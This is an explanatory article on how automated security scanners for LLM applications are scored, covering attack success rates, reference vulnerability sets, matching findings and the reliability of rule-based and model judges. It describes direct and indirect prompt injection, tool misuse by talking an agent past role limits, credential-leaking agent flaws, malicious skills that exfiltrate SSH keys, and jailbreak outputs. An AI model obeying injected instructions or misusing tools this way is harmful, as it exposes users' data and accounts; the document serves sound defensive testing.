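# Recall, precision, critical-vulnerability recall and exploit confirmation as measures of automated security scanners for LLM applications

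## What a scanner of LLM applications does and what is counted

An LLM application is software in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, answers users, reads outside data or calls tools. Examples include customer-service chatbots and coding assistants that run commands on a programmer's machine. A scanner is an automated tool that attacks or inspects LLM applications and reports weaknesses. Developers use scanners because testing by hand is slow. Models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt, so a prompt that fails several times may work on the next try.

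Four measures describe how good a scanner is. Recall is the share of known vulnerabilities it finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Critical recall is recall on only the most serious vulnerabilities. Exploit confirmation measures how many of the reported weaknesses someone has shown to be exploitable in the running application. All four rest on counts, and much of the confusion about them arises because people count different things under the same name.

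### Ways to attack an LLM application

An online shop might have an LLM support agent that answers customers' questions, retrieves help pages and old support tickets, looks up accounts, and can issue refunds through a tool.

The most obvious attack is direct prompt injection, in which a customer types instructions meant to override the developer's. This can work because the application joins the developer's trusted instructions and the customer's untrusted text into one input, and nothing in that input guarantees that the model will follow the developer's instructions over the customer's.

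In indirect prompt injection, the attacker writes instructions into a support ticket or help page, which the agent later retrieves while serving someone else, so the attacker never has to talk to the agent. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, part of an open guide to AI security, treats retrieval as a second input channel with its own access rules and recommends testing it separately from the chat window.

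Data leakage means that the application reveals information the user has no right to see, such as another customer's address. The leak can happen before the model generates any output. If the retrieval component returns documents that the user is not allowed to read, it fails the test in the OWASP guide even when the model does not repeat them.

Tool misuse means getting the agent to take an action that the user isn't entitled to. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* demonstrates this with a small purpose-built chatbot (red teaming is attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The chatbot has three tools, for weather, SharePoint documents and email, and the ordinary test user may use only the weather tool. The application puts a short note about the user's role before each message and relies on the model to act accordingly. No code enforces the limit, so anyone who can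 persuade the model to ignore it can use the other two tools as well.

There are also ordinary software flaws in the code around the model. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes one in AutoGPT, an open-source agent. A function for copying code repositories takes a web address from the model, inserts the owner's GitHub username and API key into it, and connects. The check on the address accepts any HTTPS host, so an attacker who gets his own address into the text the model reads will receive the key.

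These categories overlap, as in the AutoGPT case, where the attack enters through text that the model reads but the flaw is in conventional code. Liang and colleagues classify the path separately from the flaw. They call a path direct if it starts at an interface the attacker can reach and indirect if it starts in outside data that the agent later consumes. Either kind may depend on the model's decisions or on a bug in the surrounding software. Promptfoo's *LLM red teaming*, a guide from the makers of one scanner, instead separates threats that belong to the model, such as jailbreaks that get it to drop its safety restrictions, from threats that appear only once a developer has connected the model to data and tools. Indirect injection, leaks from retrieved documents and most tool flaws belong to the application, so a scanner that tests only the bare model can't find them.

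### Three kinds of scanner

The best-known scanners send attack prompts to a running target and judge the replies. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, compared four of them as they stood in the second half of 2024 and found the same design in each. Each test in a suite pairs an attacker, which supplies prompts intended to draw an invalid reply, with an evaluator, which labels the result a success or a failure. The attacker may be a fixed list of prompts or a language model that writes new ones. The evaluator may be a rule that looks for certain strings or a language model.

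Tools that share this design still differ. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a scanner with a large collection of "probes", each of which targets one kind of weakness and sends up to thousands of prompts in a run. Giskard needs a description of what the agent does. According to Giskard's *Scan Vulnerabilities*, one model writes attack scenarios from that description and a second model judges the replies. Promptfoo, whose maker OpenAI has announced it will acquire, separates the kind of weakness to look for from the way of delivering the attack. Microsoft's PyRIT can hold a conversation over many turns, and it can also send prompts to targets other than a model. According to Microsoft's documentation, the target of an indirect injection may be a storage account that the application reads later.

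The output of these tools is mostly a record of prompts and replies. garak's *Reporting* page lists a log of the whole scan, a second log with only the successful attacks, and a summary that groups scores by probe and by the detector that judged the replies. Someone still has to work out which flaws in the application let the attacks succeed.

Another kind of scanner reads the source code and then attacks the running system. AgentXploit takes in the target's repository (code, configuration, dependencies and documentation) and an isolated running copy. One agent traces how attacker-controlled data could reach a sensitive operation, such as changing a file or executing a command. For each path, it records the entry point, the operation, the relevant lines of code and the conditions that must hold. A second agent attempts the attack through the interface a real attacker would have, and a separate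 program checks whether the harm occurred. Each record is only a hypothesis until this check confirms it. Outsiders rarely have this much access, so the method suits developers and the auditors they hire.

The last kind of scanner inspects agent skills before anyone installs them. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as a package of written instructions, scripts and reference files that an agent loads when a task calls for it. The agent follows those instructions with whatever file, shell and network permissions the user has granted, so an unsafe skill can do damage. Some unsafe skills are malicious. The paper cites an analysis of a single campaign that put 1,184 malicious packages on ClawHub, a skill marketplace. Others are carelessly written, such as a skill that tells the agent to run commands it finds on a web page.

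A skill scanner takes a package as input and often returns a single verdict. Cisco's Skill Scanner labels each skill safe or unsafe, which *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) translates directly into "benign" or "malicious" when it compares scanners. The scanner that Gandhi and colleagues built reports individual weaknesses with the evidence for each, and it also examines skills in combination. In one of their scenarios, a backup skill copies passwords and keys into a shared folder, and a debugging skill uploads recent files from that folder to a public site. Each skill has a legitimate purpose, but together they create a vulnerability that a scanner limited to one verdict per skill cannot report.

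### Attempts, findings and vulnerabilities

Each of the three kinds of scanner therefore produces a different output: logs of attacks, descriptions of attack paths, or verdicts on packages. Comparisons between them need to account for these different units.

An attempt is one attack input sent to the target, together with the target's response. However, a scanner may send the same prompt several times. According to the reference entry for garak's *attempt*, each attempt in that tool contains one prompt and every reply to it, so a single attempt can include both successes and failures.

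A finding is one weakness that a scanner reports. A vulnerability is a weakness in the target, whether or not anyone reports it. Derczynski and colleagues give the usual cybersecurity definition, a system weakness that an adversary can exploit, but call the notion of an AI vulnerability "nebulous". Part of the difficulty is that the success of an attack on a language model depends on what the developer wanted. If the shop has never decided whether its agent may grant a refund without a receipt, nobody can say whether a customer who gets such a refund has exploited a weakness.

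Suppose a scanner sends the support agent 1,000 differently worded requests for refunds on other people's orders, and 500 of them succeed. All 500 succeed because the refund tool never checks who placed the order. The scanner has made 1,000 attempts and had 500 successes, but it has found one vulnerability, which the developer can fix by adding that check. The scanner may report it as one finding or, if it doesn't group the successes, as 500.

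Half the attempts succeeded, which is a high attack success rate (the share of attempts that the evaluator labels as successes). This shows that the refund tool is badly protected. It doesn't show whether the scanner would have detected a retriever that leaks tickets, or a help page through which an attacker can plant instructions, because none of the 1,000 prompts tested either. Once the developer adds the missing check, the same prompts will fail and the rate will fall sharply, even though the scanner is exactly as good as before.

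A Promptfoo run against NVISO's chatbot first showed 93.33% of test cases passing. A manual review found one successful attack that the evaluator had missed, which lowered the figure to 86.66%. With a more persistent attack strategy, NVISO got 73.3%. The article calls this last number a "success rate" without making clear whose success it means. If it is again the share of tests passed, the three figures fit a run of 15 test cases with two successful attacks at first and four later. The number of successful attacks would then have doubled, while the chatbot had one missing authorization check the whole time.

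The rate is still useful. Microsoft, describing its own practice in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), values testing at scale partly because it lets a team estimate how likely a particular failure is, which would help a developer decide what to fix first. But the rate describes the target under a given set of attacks, so measuring a scanner's recall requires counting vulnerabilities. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) also found, in *When Scanners Lie*, that the reported rate can change considerably when only the evaluator changes.

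Counting vulnerabilities also takes some judgment. Another AutoGPT flaw in the AgentXploit study is in a command filter that checks only the first word of a command and then passes the whole line to the system shell. An attacker can append a second command, feed code to a permitted interpreter, or open a shell inside a permitted shell. Liang and colleagues treat these as separate paths, since blocking the command separator would stop only the first. They also trace all three to one root cause, and a developer who fixed it would probably count one bug. Either count is defensible, but the people who build a test should choose one before any scanner runs. A scanner that reports only the appended command has found one of one vulnerabilities if the test counts root causes, and one of three if it counts paths.

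### Correct, wrong and missing findings

To score a scanner, testers need a target whose vulnerabilities they already know. The list of those vulnerabilities is the reference set. Matching means deciding which vulnerability on the list, if any, each finding describes.

A true positive is a finding that describes a real vulnerability. A false positive is a finding that does not, such as a report that the refund tool ignores ownership when it actually checks it. A false negative is a vulnerability in the reference set that no finding describes. True and false positives are findings, while false negatives are vulnerabilities. This difference matters when a scanner reports the same flaw twice, because two correct findings about one missing check are two true positives when counting by finding but only one when counting by vulnerability.

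Unlisted findings are correct but match nothing in the reference set, because whoever compiled it didn't know about the flaw. Liang and colleagues checked by hand all five candidates that their scanner produced for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Two were vulnerabilities within the scope of the test, two were wrong, and one was a real security problem outside the scope. They argue that calling this last one a false positive would confuse the limits of the benchmark with technical correctness, and that seems right. It can't count towards recall either, since it isn't on the list. A real flaw that is missing from the list and that no scanner reports isn't included in any of the counts.

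A fourth category, the true negative, is standard in medical testing and most of machine learning. It would be a case where nothing is wrong and the scanner correctly reports nothing. There is no sensible way to count such cases for a scanner that may report any weakness anywhere. In the support agent, one could count tools, tool parameters, documents or possible conversations, and the total could be anywhere from a handful to billions. Without a count of true negatives, testers can't calculate the false-positive rate, which divides false positives by all harmless cases, or accuracy, which includes correct decisions to report nothing. To get one, they could fix a grid of components and attack types and score each cell, but the result would then depend heavily on how fine the grid was.

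Skill scanners are the exception when they give one verdict per skill. A benchmark can include skills labelled benign, and each one the scanner passes is a true negative. This allowed Gandhi and colleagues to report a false-positive rate of 4.22% on a 556-case part of SkillTrustBench, a set of labelled skills. They also ran the scanner on 1,587 unlabelled skills from popular GitHub repositories. Three analysts examined the 59 findings and confirmed 53, leaving 6 false positives. The number of vulnerabilities the scanner missed in those repositories is unknown.

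*Context Matters* (2026) ran five scanners on 27,111 shared skills. Of the 8,402 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 6,032 were flagged by only one. For each of these, either that scanner raised a false alarm or the other four missed something, and without labels even a comparison this large can't show which.

### Two invented scanners

Two scanners examine the support agent. Its reference set has 20 vulnerabilities, 5 of which the testers have rated critical. The example and its numbers are invented.

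Scanner A makes 30 findings, of which 18 describe vulnerabilities in the reference set, 2 are correct but not in the set, and 10 are wrong. The 18 cover only 14 distinct vulnerabilities, because A reports some of them more than once. Scanner B makes 10 findings, of which 9 each describe a different vulnerability in the reference set and 1 is wrong.

| Count | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|
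| Findings | 30 | 10 |
| Findings that match the reference set | 18 | 9 |
| Unlisted findings | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong findings (false positives) | 10 | 1 |
| Distinct reference vulnerabilities found, of 20 | 14 | 9 |
| Reference vulnerabilities missed (false negatives) | 6 | 11 |
| Critical vulnerabilities found, of 5 | 2 | 4 |

Seven of the reference vulnerabilities appear in the results of both scanners. The first four rows of the table count findings and the last three count vulnerabilities, which is why A's 18 matching findings and its 6 misses don't add up to 20.

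## Building the list of known vulnerabilities and matching findings to it

Scanner A found 14 of the support agent's 20 known vulnerabilities. That figure depends on which vulnerabilities the testers listed and how closely a finding had to describe one of them to count. The same 30 findings might cover 12 of 15 vulnerabilities with a shorter list, or 11 of 20 with a stricter matching rule. Both choices directly affect recall and critical recall, and they also affect precision and exploit confirmation whenever testers score those against the same list.

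### Where the list comes from

Planting vulnerabilities is the most controlled way to get a reference set. *SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) did this with agent skills. A language model received a harmless skill and one of nine threat types, added a malicious instruction that suited the skill's purpose, and recorded the exact text of the change. Twenty skills and nine threat types gave 180 test cases. In one of them, a skill for tracking home fermentation tells the agent to "back up" the user's private SSH key to an outside server. Such a key can give access to other machines.

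Testers who plant a flaw know what and where it is, but they only learn whether a scanner finds the kinds of flaw they thought of. The target may also contain flaws they didn't plant. Mecca and colleagues ran their own scanner on 130 skills that SkillTrustBench labels as normal. It made 87 findings, and at least two of three reviewers confirmed 74 of them. A test that assumed these skills had no vulnerabilities would have counted all 74 as false positives.

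Artificial test cases can also reveal the answer. Korda and Evron (2026) point out in *OpenAnt* that file names in Juliet, a large test suite for scanners of ordinary software, include labels such as "SQL_Injection". A language model can identify the type of flaw from the file name without looking at the code.

Published vulnerabilities are more realistic. AgentXploit-Bench, which Liang and colleagues built to test their scanner, contains 72 of them from 12 open-source agent projects. The candidates came from security issues and CVE records (entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities) from 2023 to 2025. A language model narrowed these down, and people then checked each remaining case against the code and the running software. A vulnerability stayed in only if it met three conditions:

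- It allowed a concrete harm, such as running commands or reading protected files.
- The vulnerable version could run without proprietary infrastructure.
- A program outside the scanner could check whether the harm had occurred.

Liang and colleagues also ran a known exploit against each case before including it. Such checks can help catch wrong labels, which made up between 20% and 71% of the labels in common vulnerability datasets for ordinary software, according to a study cited by Korda and Evron.

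The three conditions also limit what the benchmark can contain. A commercial agent that runs only on its maker's servers can't appear in it. Flaws whose harm is hard for a program to check, such as one that lets an attacker make an agent give a customer bad advice, are unlikely to appear. Only 13 of the 72 vulnerabilities are exploited through outside data that the agent reads, although such indirect injection is one of the main worries about LLM applications.

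The mix of projects is uneven too, as 22 of the 72 vulnerabilities come from one project, GPT_Academic. In one run, the scanner found and exploited 19 of those 22 but only 24 of the 50 in other projects, so its overall score of 60% would probably have been lower with a more even mix. A set of this kind also includes only vulnerabilities that somebody has already found and disclosed. The scanner found eight more during the tests, five of them in GPT_Academic, but none counted towards its score.

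A company can build its list of known vulnerabilities from its own records instead of waiting for public disclosures. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, did this at Airbnb to test AI agents that review ordinary code. They used bug bounty reports, tests by hired security firms, and tickets from Airbnb's own engineers. A confirmed flaw must be present just before the change that fixed it and absent just after, so they can use each fix to check the entry and to find the exact version of the code to test. The list includes flaws in Airbnb's internal frameworks, which no public list would contain.

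It also has only 49 vulnerabilities and reflects how Airbnb finds flaws. Authorisation problems dominated the candidates, and the researchers had to judge how far to rebalance the sample. They also left out any problem whose fix did not change application code. This could be a serious gap for LLM applications, where a developer may fix a leak by changing the permissions on a document store.

None of these methods identifies the target's other vulnerabilities, so experts have to examine the whole application to find them. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) lists 108 vulnerabilities in three open-source practice targets, in order to test AI agents for penetration testing, which means attacking a running system to find its flaws. The paper covers penetration testing in general, not LLM applications specifically. One of the targets came from a benchmark that checks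 only whether the attacker obtains a hidden string. That check would have missed most of the 20 vulnerabilities that the experts listed in the target.

Expert annotation gives the most complete list, but it is expensive, and experts also miss flaws. Conde and colleagues built their list partly by running repeated experiments on the targets. If those experiments used the same tools that the study later compared, the list was more likely to include the flaws those tools are good at finding.

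Some reference sets mix these sources. Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Audit*, tested their code scanner on 42 vulnerabilities in 22 samples of agent software, some reproduced from CVE records and others modelled on production code. They built both the scanner and the test, so both may overlook the same kinds of vulnerability. The length of the list also affects recall. They report that Bandit, a general-purpose scanner of Python code, found 11 vulnerabilities and missed 26, but they don't account for the other five. Bandit's reported recall of 29.7% is 11 out of 37. Out of 42, it would be 26.2%.

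### Vulnerabilities that the model may already know

A language model's training data may include descriptions of a published vulnerability. A scanner built on that model could then identify the flaw from those descriptions rather than by analysing the code, and its score would be weak evidence of how it would perform on new code.

Liang and colleagues tested for this by altering the code containing 20 of their 72 vulnerabilities. They renamed functions, classes and variables, deleted the comments, and moved the relevant files. The flaws and the programs' behaviour stayed the same, and the team checked that each altered project still ran and that the known exploit still worked. They then ran the scanner's code search three times on each version. It found the vulnerability in 71.7% of runs on the original code and 68.3% of runs on the altered code. Of the 60 pairs of runs, 39 succeeded on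 both versions, 4 only on the original, 2 only on the altered one, and 15 on neither.

This drop of 3.4 percentage points is smaller than the standard deviation between the scanner's runs on the original code, which was 5.8 points. The scanner evidently didn't depend much on the original names and file locations. The result is weaker evidence about memorisation, because a model might recognise the code's logic even when the functions have different names.

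An experiment in *RustMizan* (2026) suggests that this is a real concern. It used models deliberately trained on a test set of vulnerable Rust code, which raised their scores on that set. Some alterations to the code reduced this advantage, but with alterations specific to Rust, the training still strongly affected the scores. So a small drop in score after the code is altered could mean that the model had memorised little, or that the alteration didn't disturb what it had memorised. The test by Liang and colleagues would be more informative if they also ran it on a model known to have memorised the benchmark.

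The alternative is to split vulnerabilities by date. *JavaVulBench* (2026) separates those published before a model's training cutoff, which the model may have memorised, from those published afterwards. This avoids having to choose the right alterations, but the second group shrinks as new models have later cutoffs.

It isn't clear how much memorisation inflates security scores. Korda and Evron cite an analysis of software-engineering benchmarks in which pass rates were up to 4.9 times higher on leaked samples, but *BenchChecker* (2026) notes that recent cybersecurity benchmarks showed only limited effects of the training cutoff. Newly planted vulnerabilities largely avoid this problem until someone publishes them.

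### How closely a finding has to match

Suppose a scanner reports that "the agent trusts retrieved documents". The support agent's reference set lists a related vulnerability, in which anyone who writes a support ticket can hide instructions in it that make the agent issue a refund. Has the scanner found this vulnerability?

The finding matches the known vulnerability under a loose rule, which requires only the same general weakness. It fails a strict rule, which requires it to identify how the attacker gets in and what harmful operation follows, because it mentions neither tickets nor refunds. The strict rule seems better here. The finding is true, but it would also be true of many other applications that retrieve documents, so a scanner could print it without examining this one. It also gives the developer little to fix. The scanner could satisfy the strict rule by reporting that text in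 a support ticket can make the agent call the refund tool.

AgentXploit-Bench counts a candidate only if it names the right sensitive operation and a compatible entry point that the attacker controls, with support from the code. People do this matching by hand, and the candidate doesn't have to use the wording of the public disclosure. For the AutoGPT flaw that leaks the owner's GitHub key, the candidate has to trace the whole path to the attacker's server, not just warn that credentials appear in a web address. Each vulnerability is credited at most once, however many candidates describe it.

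Zhang and colleagues instead match findings by file and line number, which requires no judgement and works well for a single dangerous function call. However, a scanner that only attacks a running application has no line numbers to report, and the flaw with the support tickets could involve the retriever, the prompt and the refund tool, all in different files. A finding can also match on file and line number while explaining the flaw incorrectly.

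Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri use a language model to judge whether the findings would have mitigated the known issue, which ties the match to what a developer needs. The finding "The agent trusts retrieved documents" would also fail this test, unless the model's judgment relied on generous assumptions about what a developer would do with it.

### From matches to counts

When several tools produce hundreds of findings, matching them by hand becomes slow. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), which studies language models that look for vulnerabilities, calls matching the hardest part of scaling up the study. Conde and colleagues propose a protocol that automates most of the matching.

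The protocol starts with a structured record for each vulnerability, which can include a name, a category, a description and additional information. The record's level of detail affects which findings match it. If the record for the ticket flaw read only "indirect prompt injection", any finding about that class of attack would seem to match. If it quoted one particular malicious ticket, a scanner that exploited the same flaw with a different ticket might get no credit.

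A language model then compares each finding with every record. The model receives the finding's title, description and steps to reproduce, with instructions not to judge by wording alone. It may link one finding to several vulnerabilities, or several findings to one. Conde and colleagues deliberately make this step permissive because findings and records are often too vague to identify a unique match.

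Next, an assignment step turns the links into counts. Each finding can have at most one vulnerability and each vulnerability at most one finding. Among all the assignments that obey this rule, the protocol picks one with as many pairs as possible. In mathematical terms, if V is the set of known vulnerabilities and E is the set of links, it chooses the largest subset M of E in which no finding and no vulnerability appears twice. This is a maximum bipartite matching, which Conde and colleagues compute with a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm. Then:

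true positives = |M|  
false negatives = |V| − |M|

For example, suppose finding 1 could describe vulnerability X or Y, while findings 2 and 3 could each describe only X. Pairing finding 1 with X would leave no finding for Y, so the scanner would get one credit. Pairing finding 1 with Y and finding 2 with X gives it two. Finding 3 then counts as a duplicate under the protocol, because the only vulnerability it could describe is already paired. A finding that could not describe any vulnerability on the list is a false positive.

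Under this protocol, Scanner A's 18 matching findings would count as 14 true positives and 4 duplicates. Its 2 unlisted findings would initially count as false positives, along with the 10 wrong ones.

Conde and colleagues warn that some apparent duplicates are different flaws with descriptions too vague to tell apart. Vague findings can also receive too much credit. The assignment maximizes the number of pairs, so a vague finding linked to several vulnerabilities will tend to get credit for one that no specific finding has covered. "The agent trusts retrieved documents" could earn only one credit, but three similar findings could earn three. One-to-one assignment stops a scanner from raising its score by reporting the same vulnerability repeatedly, but the rule for what counts as a link still needs to be reasonably strict.

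In the last part of the protocol, experts periodically review new kinds of unmatched findings, add the real vulnerabilities to the reference set, and rewrite records that are too vague or too narrow. The evaluators can then rescore earlier results automatically.

This changes scanners' scores even when the scanners themselves have not changed. If the testers added A's two unlisted findings to the support agent's list, A would have found 16 of 22 vulnerabilities and B 9 of 22, which would lower B's recall from 45% to 41%. Scores are therefore comparable only when they use the same version of the list. *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark for scanners of ordinary code, accepts new labels from outside contributors and versions its scoring. The additions are also biased towards flaws that the tested tools can find, because flaws that every tool misses are never reviewed.

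Language models seem fairly good at matching findings to known vulnerabilities, though the evidence is limited. Conde and colleagues checked their matching protocol against 50 findings that security researchers had sorted by hand. GPT-5.4 Mini got about one wrong on average, by labelling a true positive as a duplicate. But the researchers had picked 25 findings that matched different vulnerabilities and 25 false positives, so the sample contained no real duplicates and didn't test whether the protocol recognises them.

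In two studies of ordinary software, models were wrong more often when they reported a mismatch than when they reported a match. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), the model agreed with two human annotators on 48 of 50 findings and rejected real matches in the other two. In *Beyond True or False* (2026), GPT-5 was wrong in 9.0% of the cases where it reported a mismatch and 1.5% of those where it reported a match. If this pattern holds for LLM applications, automatic matching makes scanners look slightly worse than they are.

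### Matches that remain uncertain

Some findings are too vague to match confidently to a specific vulnerability. Mecca and colleagues report a range to account for these. They compared four skill scanners, including their own, on the 180 planted injections and on 165 more from Skill-Inject, an independently built benchmark. All four used Claude Sonnet 5 as the underlying model.

For the three scanners from other developers, a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared each finding with the recorded injection and classified it as a confirmed match, a plausible match, a non-match or a case with insufficient evidence. The lower bound on recall is the share of injections with a confirmed match. The upper bound also includes injections with only a plausible match.

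| Scanner | Skills flagged, of 180 planted | Injections located, of 180 planted | Skills flagged, of 165 from Skill-Inject | Injections located, of 165 from Skill-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSecurer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Skill Scanner (Cisco) | 95.6% | 93.9% | 100% | 78.8–79.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 96.7% | 53.9–93.9% | 95.8% | 47.3–85.5% |

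A scanner flags a skill if it reports anything about it. Cisco's Skill Scanner flagged every skill from Skill-Inject but located only about 79% of the injections. Many of its findings concern general matters such as missing permission declarations. SkillSpector, with its language model switched off, flagged 80% of the same skills and located about 30% of the injections. A test based only on whether each skill was flagged would have counted every flagged skill as a success, even when the scanner missed the injection.

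Raw finding counts are no better a guide. SkillSpector reported 757 findings on the 180 planted cases. In 173 of the 179 skills it flagged, it reported the same text more than once under different labels.

The choice between a strict and a loose matching rule changes the ranking. On Skill-Inject, Skill Scanner leads AI-Infra-Guard by 78.8% to 47.3% if only confirmed matches count, but AI-Infra-Guard leads by 85.5% to 79.4% if plausible matches count as well. AI-Infra-Guard's reports often consist of generic labels such as "data exfiltration", so its score depends heavily on whether plausible matches are counted.

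Mecca and colleagues checked the model's sorting of 64 cases by hand and agreed with it in 52 (81%). The sample had eight cases for each combination of scanner and benchmark. Ten of the 12 disagreements were among the 16 AI-Infra-Guard cases. The reviewers deliberately favoured uncertain cases, so the error rate over all findings is probably lower. Still, the true figure for AI-Infra-Guard could lie outside the reported range, particularly because the upper bound excludes cases with insufficient evidence.

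SkillSecurer's own 100% comes from a different procedure. Its verifier automatically accepts a finding if the quoted evidence closely resembles the planted text. Otherwise, a language model decides yes or no, with no category for plausible matches. The planted cases were also built from 20 skills in which SkillSecurer had previously reported nothing. SkillSecurer found one more of the 180 planted injections than SkillSpector and two more of the 165 in Skill-Inject, differences too small to show that it is the better scanner.

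## Deciding whether an attack attempt succeeded

For scanners that send prompts, every finding begins with the evaluator's label on a response. If the label is wrong, the scanner may report a weakness that doesn't exist or miss one that its prompts triggered. Matching the findings against a reference set later can't recover a successful attack that the evaluator labeled a failure.

### Rules and language-model judges

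Some rule-based evaluators check for a sign of success, such as a string that the attack tried to make the model print. They can also use patterns to find text with a known form, such as an API key. Others check for refusal phrases like "I cannot help with that" and count any response without one as a success. Rule-based evaluators need little computation and always give the same label to the same response. According to Erez and colleagues, they make up 82% of the built-in evaluators in version 0.13.2 of garak.

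Rule-based evaluators typically err by taking a word out of context. In an example from Brokman and colleagues, a model announced that it was "able and willing to make unethical content". Giskard's evaluator recorded this response as safe because its rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal.

A language-model judge receives the response, usually with the attack prompt and instructions on what counts as success. It can recognise a refusal in any wording, but it may misapply its instructions. In another example from the same paper, a PyRIT attack prompt called for two answers, one normal and one "jailbroken". The target's first answer was a refusal, and its second explained how to hide one's tracks on restricted websites. The judge noted that the second answer gave the information, but still labelled the attempt a failure because the response contained a refusal.

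Both kinds of evaluator normally read only text. If the support agent replies that it has refunded a stranger's order, either kind would probably record a success, even if the agent never called the refund tool. An external verifier that checks the shop's records would catch this error.

### The 2024 comparison of four scanners

Brokman and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how often such errors happen. They ran four scanners (garak, Giskard, PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval, which mainly tests models that write code) against four language models, including GPT-4o and LLaMA 3. They then labelled 1,045 attacks and responses by hand and compared their labels with the scanners' own.

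All four scanners made errors, with the highest error rate, 37%, in one of garak's attack categories. Brokman and colleagues concluded that PyRIT and Giskard, which relied more on language-model judges, had the most reliable evaluators. That ranking is less certain than the finding that all four made errors, because some of the printed error margins look too small for the number of labels behind them. For example, the margin for PyRIT's jailbreak attacks on one model is 0.01%, based on 120 labelled prompts. The team also excluded every response whose outcome was ambiguous, so error rates on ordinary output were probably higher.

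The results are now mainly of historical interest. garak has since started to document the quality of its evaluators, which it calls detectors. An example results file in garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, dated January 2026, gives precision and recall for 38 of them. These figures are for labels on single responses, not for vulnerabilities.

### The evaluator as part of the formula

Attack success rate is often written as if it belonged to the target alone. Erez and colleagues make the evaluator an explicit argument:

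ASR(E) = (1/N) × Σ E(xᵢ, M(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is the i-th attack prompt, M(xᵢ) is the target's response, and N is the number of attempts. The evaluator E returns 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed.

Their second formula measures how often two evaluators disagree:

D = (1/N) × Σ 1{E₁(xᵢ, M(xᵢ)) ≠ E₂(xᵢ, M(xᵢ))}

The term in the sum is 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match, so D is the share of responses on which the evaluators disagree. Their attack success rates can't differ by more than D, but they may differ by much less. Suppose that, out of 100 responses, the first evaluator alone labels 10 as successes and the second alone labels a different 10. Then D is 20%, yet both report the same rate. A developer who compared only the rates would miss all 20 disagreements.

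### Replacing garak's evaluators

Erez and colleagues applied these formulas to garak 0.13.2. They scanned Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini three times each, using 25 attack categories and up to 100 prompts per category in each scan. They report about 23,000 prompt-response pairs in total, but their appendix gives a maximum of 1,800 per scan, which would limit the nine scans to 16,200. Both garak's default evaluators and a judge built on Grok-4.1 labelled every response. The judge used one general set of instructions.

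The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than 50% in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in the Misleading category. Two evaluators that tossed coins would disagree about half the time, so the paper's description of rates above 50% as near-random consistency does not fit the 97% rate. In that category, the two seem to have applied almost opposite definitions of success.

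Disagreement doesn't show which evaluator is right, so a third model, GPT-5.2, labeled the responses in the 22 unstable categories as a reference. The default evaluators agreed with its labels 72% of the time, and the Grok judge agreed 89% of the time.

Both figures are averages that weight each category equally, and three categories account for more than half of the gap. The default evaluators agreed with the reference on only 2% of responses in Misleading, 21% in MalwareGen (which asks for malicious code) and 37% in Divergence. Without these three, the averages would be about 81% and 88%. Both figures also exclude the three stable categories, so the default evaluators' agreement over a whole scan is probably somewhat higher than 72%.

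The default was better in four categories:

| Category | Default evaluator | Grok-4.1 judge |
|---|---|---|
| AV Spam Scanning | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| ANSI Escape | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| Leak Replay | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| TAP | 82.1% | 74.6% |

This isn't too surprising for the first three, where success depends largely on whether particular text appears in the response, which a rule is well suited to checking.

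A developer needn't replace every rule with a judge. Replacing the default in the few categories with the largest gains raised average agreement to 81.9% and added about 15 cents to the cost of a scan. Agreement peaked at 89.9% with 17 replacements and fell slightly to 89.3% with all 22, at an extra cost of $5.25. A majority vote among three judges reached 88.1%, no better than the Grok judge alone.

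### How far to trust the reference judge

GPT-5.2 is also a language model, so the 72% and 89% measure agreement with another judge. To check its labels, the study's first author labelled 200 responses and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. GPT-5.2 alone counted a success in 10 of the 14 disagreements, and the author alone did in the other 4.

If the 93% applies across the 22 categories, the main result probably holds. Even if every error in the reference had counted against the default evaluators and in favour of the Grok judge, correcting a 7% error would move the averages to about 79% for the default evaluators and 82% for the judge, leaving the judge narrowly ahead.

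Results for single categories are much less reliable, because 200 labels over 25 categories is an average of only eight each. The default's 0.3-point lead in ANSI Escape is not meaningful, especially as GPT-5.2 made three of its 14 errors in that category. The human annotator also followed the same success criteria as the judges, so the check tests whether GPT-5.2 applied those criteria well, but not whether they fit what each garak test was built to detect.

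Erez and colleagues also report that attack success rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points either way. They draw a bar around each category's rate that extends in each direction by D, which is 1 minus the agreement between the Grok judge and GPT-5.2. If the two evaluators disagree on 33% of responses, their rates differ by 33 points only if every disagreement goes in the same direction. The bar therefore shows the largest possible effect of the judge's errors, measured against the reference. The 33-point maximum is puzzling, because the paper's table gives 59.5% agreement in the Topic category, which would make the bar extend about 40 points.

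The appendix mislabels these bars as "confidence intervals". A confidence interval describes the uncertainty from testing a limited number of prompts. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) shows how to calculate one by treating each prompt as an independent trial that succeeds or fails. With 50 successes in 100 prompts, the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%, and with 500 in 1,000 it narrows to about 47% to 53%. The bars in the garak study would stay just as wide with ten times as many prompts. A confidence interval can also be very narrow when the evaluator is badly wrong, because its calculation assumes the labels are correct.

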